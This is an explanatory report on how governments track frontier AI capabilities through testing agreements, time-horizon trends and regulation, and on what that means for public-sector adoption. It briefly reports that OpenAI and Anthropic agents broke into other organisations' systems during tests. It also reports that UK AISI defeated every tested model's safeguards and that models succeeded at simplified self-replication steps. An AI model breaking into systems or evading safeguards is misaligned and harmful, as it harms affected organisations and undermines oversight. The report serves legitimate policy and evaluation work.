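# How governments keep track of frontier AI and encourage its use across the economy

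## What governments need to know about AI, and why adoption depends on it

Governments need to know what the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and how they are likely to develop. They also want public bodies and private firms to use AI well. These two tasks require different staff and skills, but the second depends on the first. An agency that signs a contract for a computer system to run until 2032 is making an assumption about what AI will be able to do then, even if nobody at the agency has thought about it.

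### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those their developers have not released. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind today's chatbots, can draft a letter, write software and explain a tax form, whereas a chess program can only play chess. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* defines frontier AI similarly, as models that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. Under both definitions, which models count as frontier changes as more capable ones are developed.

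Frontier AI capabilities soon become widely available. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Unreleased models matter too, because some risks now appear while developers are still building a system, as UK AISI noted in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

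A *capability* is something a model can do to a stated standard, such as translating a business letter without errors that change its meaning. *Evaluations* are structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. One widely used measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, with length counted as the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, according to the definition in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

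At the end of 2026, frontier models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports METR's latest figures. They are weaker at work that calls for judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

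*Strategic awareness* is a government's ability to monitor frontier AI, judge where it is heading and work out what that means for policy. For example, an interior ministry has strategic awareness of AI translation if it knows how well models translate written statements today, has a view on when they will be able to translate live speech, and has worked out what both mean for the interpreters it hires. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) divides the work into four activities: following trends in capability, studying the effects on society, assessing threats to national security, and finding out where other countries stand.

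*Adoption* is when a person or organisation starts using a technology regularly in their work. A clerk has adopted a chatbot if she drafts every routine letter with it, but not if she tried it once out of curiosity. Vaintrob (2025) points out in *The AI Adoption Gap* that adoption happens at several depths, from one employee using an assistant to an institution automating a whole process or changing how it reaches decisions. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through an economy over time, as when one accountant in a town starts using AI and five years later nearly all of them do. Figures on diffusion often use a looser measure than adoption. For instance, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports the share of the world's working-age people who use AI, which was 17.8% in early 2026, up from 16.3% a quarter before.

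*Forward-looking adoption* means adopting AI in a way that allows for the capabilities expected over the life of the investment. Builders do something similar when they lay empty conduit in a new office for future cables.

### From information to use

These terms describe steps in a chain. Somebody gathers information about what models can do, and somebody uses it to judge where the technology is going. That judgement has to reach the departments that make decisions, which then use AI themselves and influence how firms use it. What departments and firms learn from using AI goes back to the people who judge where it is going.

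Negele and colleagues trace this reasoning to Sherman Kent's 1949 book on strategic intelligence. Kent argued that policy makers without an accurate picture of adversaries, technology and threats will make systematically poor decisions, however large their resources. Because this is an argument rather than a measured effect, it is worth testing on a particular case.

Suppose a tax authority plans a new casework system in early 2027. The system will read taxpayers' letters, match them to records and propose decisions on refunds, penalties and appeals. Building it takes eighteen months, and the supplier then runs it for the rest of a five-year contract.

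If the authority has no good information about capabilities, its specification will reflect what staff remember of a chatbot they tried in 2024 and what suppliers choose to tell them. It may pay for an elaborate set of rules to sort letters that an ordinary model could already sort, or buy an automated appeals officer that does not work. Reading the public record more carefully helps only to a point. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started its case for better government capacity from the conclusion that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the US government is playing catch-up (CNAS, 2025). Outsiders also learn late. METR (2026) had concluded by 23 September that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the developer Anthropic, was a substantial step above an earlier one on checkable tasks, but did not publish that summary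 until 9 November. Outsiders do not learn some things at all. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even with good information about the present, the authority has to guess what models will be able to do in 2028, when the system opens. If the length of task that models can manage keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in the eighteen months of building, a 32-fold increase that would turn a week's work into more than half a year's. At the slower pace that held from 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, the increase would be less than eightfold. Over all five years, the faster rate would give an increase of more than 100,000-fold, which no planner should take literally. Someone therefore has to judge how long the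 trend will last and how much of it carries over to tax casework.

Specialists find this hard too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast on 14 January 2026 that by the end of the year the best model would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks, with an 80th percentile of roughly 40 hours. By 5 March the forecast already seemed much too conservative to her. A new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The working week that Faisal reports for November is near the top of her January range, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

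The authority can err by fixing the design around what models do in 2027, or by letting experienced caseworkers go in expectation of automation that arrives late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem in managing risk, the *evidence dilemma*. Policy makers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

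If another part of government has the facts about a model and has judged them soundly, but the tax authority hears none of this, the tax authority will sign the same contract it would have signed without any test. Publishing the results is not enough to prevent this. UK AISI's public Frontier AI Trends Report presents two years of its results and, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. An official can read all of it and still not know whether a model can correctly apply a late-filing penalty to a self-employed plumber with three years of muddled returns. Someone who knows both tax and models has to work that out. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which ministers commissioned Matt Clifford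 to write, proposed an AI lead for each of the government's main missions and a central team to follow capabilities and work with those leads.

An authority may know everything it needs to about AI and still fail to adopt it. Vaintrob lists familiar reasons in the US federal government, among them scarce technical staff, old computer systems, convoluted purchasing and little reward for officials who try something new. Delay does more harm when the technology is improving quickly. Suppose the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every six months, and the authority always uses models that are a year behind. When frontier models can complete eight-hour tasks, the authority's models can complete two-hour tasks. When frontier models reach 32 hours, the authority's reach eight. The ratio stays at four to one, but the gap grows from six hours to 24. Vaintrob uses this point,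 that a fixed lag in time becomes a growing gap in capability, to argue that governments should adopt AI early to stay competent.

Use also produces knowledge that tests miss. After six months the caseworkers will know that the system handles address changes well and misreads letters that refer to an earlier dispute. If nobody records this, the government will repeat the mistake in its next contract, and its forecasters will keep working from test scores alone. AI developers have found a similar gap between test results and everyday use in their own offices. OpenAI reported that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that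 at an 80% success rate, task lengths inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times those OpenAI recorded internally and 41 times those Google recorded. These multiples compare an estimate with companies' own records of messier work, so they are better evidence that a large gap exists than of its exact size. A tax authority's work is messy too, so a gap of anything like that size would matter more to it than the latest benchmark result.

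### Why one ministry cannot do this alone

A technology ministry can run tests once for everyone, but it cannot know every question the results should answer, because the same capability means different things to different departments. For example, when models can find flaws in software, defence planners want to know whether this favours the attacker or the defender. In finance, the urgent issue may be repairs. Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, relays a report that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. A health ministry has to ask how quickly hospitals can update old equipment without switching it off, and a labour ministry has to ask whether demand for security engineers will rise or fall. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, wrote in *A major step change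 in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

Outside cyber security, policymakers' questions about AI differ even more. Negele and colleagues note that labour policy depends on knowing which sectors will be automated first, while foreign policy depends on knowing which countries have access to which capabilities. Finance ministries that rely heavily on taxing wages also care about which sectors will be automated first.

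In health and education, governments need evidence about particular uses of AI. Clifford describes a £21 million fund that helps hospitals in England use AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. For each hospital, the important fact is how often a tool misses disease in its own patients. He also cites a pilot with teachers in which a government tool, drawing on suitably prepared material, marked the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds with 92% accuracy. An education ministry needs to know whether that figure holds for older pupils and other subjects. It also needs to know what homework is still worth setting, which marking trials can't show.

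### When awareness and adoption come apart

A country can be good at keeping track of frontier AI and weak at adopting it, or the reverse. American companies build most of the leading models, and the US Commerce Department has a centre for testing them, yet Microsoft ranked the United States 21st for AI use in early 2026, with 31.3% of working-age people using it. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 70.1%. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits the leading countries with early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government adoption. Those countries include Ireland and Spain, neither of which had an AI safety institute when Negele and colleagues assessed Europe's preparedness in late 2025. France was the only EU member state that had one.

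These comparisons are limited because Microsoft sells AI, concedes that its measure is imperfect, and counts people rather than measuring how well their governments use the technology. But evidence from inside governments supports the same conclusion. Britain set up its testing institute in 2023. A year later its National Audit Office warned, in a passage quoted in the Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024* (2024), of risks to value for money unless the government established which department owned the strategy for AI adoption in the public sector. Vaintrob found that the US Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies could lag far behind even if the federal government as a whole looked active.

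Heavy use can even mislead officials about how much they know. Negele and colleagues caution against inferring what AI can do from how widely people use it. A tax authority whose caseworkers all consult a chatbot every day has learned a good deal about that chatbot, but it may know nothing about AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. It might then sign a five-year contract that assumes a person will be involved at every step.

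## How governments test frontier models and obtain information from developers

Officials learn about the AI tools they use by working with them every day. To learn about other systems, including unreleased models, a government has to run tests or get information from developers. Britain, the EU and the United States have each built different parts of the capacity to do this.

### The case for measuring AI inside government

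In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic made an early case for governments to measure AI development themselves. Clark worked for an AI developer, so he had a stake in how governments would do this. They complained that officials learned about AI through slow, haphazard meetings with experts, even though governments used regular figures to manage inflation and road traffic.

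Whittlestone and Clark used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty, such as how well a face recognition system works for people with different skin types. They used "monitoring" to mean repeating the measurement so that officials notice changes. Their main example began in 2018, when the Gender Shades project found that several companies' systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

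They expected that governments would get early warning of risks and opportunities, could check whether products met regulations, and would know which research to fund. If governments did the core work in-house, they would also have staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments. Outside laboratories could run some of the tests, provided that government set the objectives and kept the data. Without such a scheme, they predicted, new systems would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried laws, while companies would pay for measurements that suited their own interests.

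Whittlestone and Clark made these forecasts when proposing a programme, with no trial to support them. Their plan would have given officials only the information an ordinary customer could get, a limit governments have since abandoned. That information was enough to test face recognition systems already on sale, but customers cannot test an unreleased model, so a government needs the developer's cooperation or a law to do so.

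### From access agreement to public summary

An evaluation usually starts with an access agreement. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit inside NIST, negotiates these with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before and after a model's public release and allow testers to work in classified facilities.

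What testers can learn depends on which version of the model they receive. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks one to break into a server may learn only that it refuses. According to NIST, developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which let testers find out what the model could do for someone who got round the refusals.

Testers then choose the tasks. They can start with a harm that worries the government and work out what a person would have to do to cause it. Attacking a company's network, for example, means finding a flaw in its software, writing code to exploit it and moving from one machine to the next. Exam questions test the necessary knowledge with little effort and give clear scores. A mock network takes longer to build, but shows whether the model can carry out the steps in sequence. Testers also need a comparison,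 such as an earlier model or skilled people attempting the same tasks, because a score of 40% means little by itself.

During testing, the model attempts each task several times, often with tools such as a browser or a program for running code. The number of attempts can change the conclusion. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.9²⁰). That higher figure is the relevant one if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but if one failure would give the attacker away, the success rate on a single try matters instead.

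Small sets of tasks make test results less certain. If a model solves 40 tasks out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 30% to 50%, so a later model that solves 46 may be no better. Better tools and instructions can also raise a model's score, so failure in a short test is weaker evidence than success.

The results go first to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release, and to agencies, which can prepare for what the model will make possible. NIST says its agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and give government a clear understanding of AI capabilities. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, though the developer still decided whether to release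 a model.

A public summary is optional. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 40 evaluations were thorough, or how many led a developer to change anything.

### Britain's testers and the EU's legal powers

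UK AISI has the strongest testing capacity in Europe. It started in 2023 with £100 million, and the government pledged another £240 million in its 2025 spending review, according to Negele and colleagues. Exemptions from normal civil service hiring and pay rules helped it recruit a team of leading researchers within three months. It has wide-ranging access to leading American models. It also has a team that tracks warning signs and writes briefs for decision makers.

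UK AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release, or explain how it trained a model. Testers cannot reliably work out from what a finished model does which data the developer used, how much computing power went into training, or whether the training material included questions like those in the test. Forecasters would want this information even more than safety testers would, because a developer's training plans are evidence about its next model, while test scores describe one that already exists.

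The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks. According to Negele and colleagues, no other body in the world has its mandate to gather information on frontier developers and regulate them. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches a threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has reached this threshold when its training has used 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

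The office needs people who can read the documents and test the models to make use of these powers. Its starting budget was €46 million, less than half of UK AISI's initial funding, although it covers a much larger jurisdiction. The gap in testing may be even wider, because AI safety is only one of the office's six units and the others work on subjects such as robotics and healthcare. Negele and colleagues judged its team too small to keep the EU institutions informed about frontier AI, let alone the member states. The office also has no remit for defence or national security, which are national responsibilities. If a model became good at attacking military networks, the office could examine it as a risk to the European market, but each country would have to do its own defence assessment.

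France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA) is a consortium of existing evaluation and security bodies. The national security secretariat and a directorate of the economics and finance ministry jointly supervise it. Building the institute from existing bodies let France use expertise it already had, but Negele and colleagues cite critics who say that INESIA lacks UK AISI's stable budget and flexibility, and that its members may become rivals or fail to share what they know.

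Germany has no equivalent institute. It has AI specialists in the Chancellery, several ministries and the Federal Office for Information Security, but nobody is responsible for bringing their knowledge together. When Negele and colleagues wrote, Germany did not take part in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and many of the German scientists who might have staffed an institute worked in Silicon Valley or for foreign institutes.

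These comparisons come from an assessment that RAND Europe, a research organisation, published with the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Its researchers reviewed about 300 sources between July and November 2025 to assess whether European governments had a comprehensive, up-to-date picture of frontier AI. They concluded that continental Europe was behind Britain, more because of a lack of political will than a shortage of experts.

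The ranking is plausible, but the method can't show how much better informed British ministers are. The researchers compared budgets, legal mandates and staffing, and did not check whether officials in one country judged AI progress more accurately than those in another. They restricted their core review to English-language publications, which particularly weakens their assessments of France and Germany. Their estimate of at least 300 British staff came from a government source and included people working on AI policy across UK AISI and its parent department. They suggested that this expertise had helped Britain secure access to American models and a £31 billion investment agreement, but Britain had other advantages, including being home to Google DeepMind.

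### The American centre and the June 2026 order

The United States is home to most of the leading developers, but its testing centre, CAISI, receives only $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that no statute authorises CAISI, and argues that Congress should pass one so that a future administration cannot easily redirect the centre's work.

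*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed building American policy around a stronger CAISI. It used the term *situational awareness* for much the same thing as strategic awareness. To build that awareness, it called for CAISI to lead on AI risks across the federal government, with enough money to do so.

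In 2026 the administration gave the most sensitive work to other agencies. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST's director has a consulting role through the Commerce Department, and the order does not mention CAISI.

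The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a company can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the company and government select together.

The order's period of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to trusted partners, and a company could offer five days instead. News reports often described the period as 30 days before public release, but the public might get the model later than the partners do. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

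The framework was finished in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Representatives of more than ten companies reviewed it at a closed meeting on 4 August, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Officials told them that for now the tests would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September.

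Testing that leaves out open-weight models has a large gap, since the best of them are only months behind closed models on cyber tasks. Testing before release matters more for open models because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards later, but cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Meanwhile, CAISI lost two directors. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials had pushed out Collin Burns after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told the centre in June to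 pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order.

The Associated Press (AP) reported on 8 November that the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The AP gave no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have little chance of spotting one because the centre no longer publishes its research.

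### Whether access should be voluntary

Developers have cooperated with American officials by handing over unreleased models and removing safeguards for testers. An ordinary inspection law might not have secured this access. Voluntary agreements are also easier to revise than statutes, which is an advantage when models change every few months.

The weakness of voluntary testing is that developers can refuse it. The Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps in the June order: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Egan and colleagues expected the problem to grow because companies have more to lose from openness over time. They wanted Congress to protect employees who report dangers, and the White House to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing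 in case voluntary arrangements failed.

In practice, American developers' cooperation with the government may not be fully voluntary. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two of its most capable models offline, according to 高. The Brennan Center (2026) described the episode as a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved each customer. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the result was a "soft compliance" system, in which a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

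Companies still face government control under a voluntary system but can't read the rules in advance, which weakens the claim that such a system spares them from control. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint before the August meeting, asking the White House for its evaluation criteria and its grounds for restricting Anthropic's models.

Developers disagree about what should replace the present system. 高 reports that Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block high-risk models, while OpenAI wants a single federal standard in place of separate state laws. Google has proposed an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by government, to check voluntary audits. Companies that favour open-weight models, including Meta and Nvidia, oppose early restrictions on the models themselves. All of these companies would be subject to the rules they recommend,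 so their views are poor evidence of what would serve the public.

In September, six companies signed a White House commitment to stronger internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A legal duty would at least cover every large developer on the same terms. The EU's experience suggests that such a duty would need money and skilled staff, which the American centre also lacks.

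### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power company's software would help anyone who wanted to do the same. If developers know the test questions, they can train a model to answer them without making it safer or more capable in general. Companies may also be less willing to share unreleased models if their competitors will read the results.

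These reasons apply to different kinds of information. Attack methods and test questions need protection, but a statement that a model can complete a certain type of attack without help reveals much less. The administration keeps the threshold and the framework secret, as well as the tests. A hospital that wants to know whether attacks on its systems have become easier needs the conclusion but has little use for the test questions.

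The order does provide for some information sharing. It set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute repairs. Agencies must also make security tools available to organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks. These measures may work well for urgent repairs, but they will not help education or labour ministries learn what the latest models can do, because the classified tests do not cover their questions.

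Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish again as far as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he accepted that the NSA had expertise the government needed, but argued that open findings help other researchers improve their tests. He cited CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had warned businesses considering those models. This example supports publishing results on models already in use, but it is weaker support for publishing results on unreleased American models, whose developers might stop cooperating.

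Some public work has continued through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October that the company Scale had released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Other people can run a public benchmark, but only on models they have access to, so it does not replace the centre's findings on models that are still secret.

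### Who sets the threshold and who applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is badly chosen or testers misjudge a model, no outsider has the information to catch the mistake. Whether testers give a model 20 attempts or one, for instance, could determine whether it meets the threshold.

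The wording is less clear than this objection implies. Under the order, the director decides the threshold after consulting other officials, but developers will work with "the Federal Government" to find out whether a model is covered. The director may make both decisions in practice. The unpublished framework presumably specifies who makes each decision, which is another reason to publish at least that part of it.

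An agency that both sets standards and tests products against them is not unusual. The US road safety regulator, for example, sets vehicle standards and runs crash tests. The Associated Press contrasts it with AI testing because it shares its data with the public. Manufacturers and independent engineers can therefore challenge its conclusions. Outsiders cannot do this if an agency keeps its threshold secret.

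The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days. The assessors' independence is also a problem, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. These centres could catch technical errors but might be slow to criticise a sponsor. An assessor that also reported to Congress would be better placed to criticise one.

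### Models that only the developer uses

Most of these arrangements assume that a company will eventually release its model. But developers also use unreleased models internally, and these models can cause harm. According to 高, OpenAI and Anthropic had both confirmed before the August meeting that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

The June order only partly covers unreleased models. A developer may ask whether a model under development meets the threshold, but the 30-day access period comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so it has no start date if the company plans no release. CAISI's agreements cover more in practice, since it has tested models that remained unreleased, though only with the developer's consent. The same is true of UK AISI.

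The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a model that writes much of the code for the company's next product. The developer could call this internal research, while a regulator could argue that the product depended on it.

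California has the most direct reporting duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger.

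A government learns something about danger from these reports, but very little about capability. If its assessment found no catastrophic risk, a developer could comply fully without revealing that an internal model now does a month's work by itself. The developer also writes the assessment, and the state receives only a summary. A federal official planning a five-year contract, or trying to judge how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones, would need to know what the best internal model can do, how much of the developer's own research it carries out, and how long the developer expects to use it internally before releasing it.

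## How officials judge where AI is heading

A tax authority planning a system for 2028 has to judge what AI models that don't exist yet will be able to do. Officials can make that judgment by extending past trends, asking experts, writing scenarios, or agreeing in advance which test results would make them change their plans. All of these methods rely on the same few sets of tests, so two of them can produce the same wrong answer.

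### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation starts from dated measurements of successive models and produces a projected capability for a future date. For time horizons, METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve giving the model's chance of success at every task length. METR reads the 50% time horizon off the point where the curve crosses 50%. Among the best models of each period the horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a short formula describes it:

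H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the time horizon today, t is the time from now, and d is the doubling time in the same unit as t. If H₀ is 40 hours, the working week that frontier models could manage at the end of 2026, and t is 24 months, the forecast depends on which measured doubling time an official chooses.

| Doubling time (d) | Origin of the figure | Growth in two years | Time horizon after two years |
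|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's latest, November 2026 | 102-fold | 4,060 hours, about two working years |
| 4.2 months | METR, models since 2023 | 53-fold | 2,100 hours, about one working year |
| 4.7 months | UK AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 34-fold | 1,380 hours, about eight months |
| 7 months | METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | 11-fold | 430 hours, about eleven weeks |
| 8 months | UK AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8-fold | 320 hours, eight weeks |

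The UK AISI rates come from cyber tasks and METR's from software tasks, so the table's five forecasts don't all measure the same thing, but they show how much the rate matters. Shortening the doubling time d from 4.2 months to 3.6 nearly doubles the result. An error in the starting horizon H₀ is less troublesome because it changes every forecast by the same proportion. Starting from 20 hours, for example, would halve them all. An error in d has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast looks. If the true doubling time is 10% shorter than 4.2 months, the horizon will be 12% above the forecast after six months and 55% above it after two years.

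METR's uncertainty about the doubling time, d, is wider than 10%. *METR Benchmarking*, a Metavert reference page that reports values from METR's data file, gives the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That interval implies between 25-fold and 130-fold growth over two years.

The choice of starting year matters even more. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubled every 196 days for models since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. Over two years, the slowest rate gives 13-fold growth and the fastest nearly 300-fold. Nobody can tell from the data which period the next two years will resemble.

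The estimated trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested a different weakness. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even where only a few people tried the task or nobody succeeded. Allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in them could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Officials can therefore trust the estimated growth rate more than the estimated horizons, though a 10% error in the growth rate still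 compounds over two years. The analyst could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the growth rate.

A tenfold increase in task length may also be easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models moved through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a horizon of an hour, so a trend fitted to those years may exaggerate how fast ability was growing. Outside that range, Fithian's curve of difficulty against task length is close to the straight line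 that METR assumes.

### Britain's public record of trends

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the most complete trend data from a government tester. It draws on tests of more than 30 systems. The table shows some of its main results.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | under 5% success, late 2023 | over 40%, mid-2025 |
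| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | under 5% success, early 2023 | over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | 60% above them, 2025 |

In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model to complete a cyber task that normally requires more than ten years of experience. The institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time.

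Progress was uneven. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but failed to put them together in the right order. Safeguards had improved for some systems. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. UK AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

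Some of the most useful evidence came from studies of people. Non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Ministers can learn more about whether AI makes a dangerous task easier from this comparison than from a model's exam score.

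UK AISI told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. It did not name the models, so officials cannot look up a tool their department is about to buy. It also thought it might be underestimating what models could do, because it often could not retrain them for a task and did not give them as much computing time as they could use. In one experiment, two weeks of work on a model's tools and instructions raised its cyber score by nearly ten percentage points.

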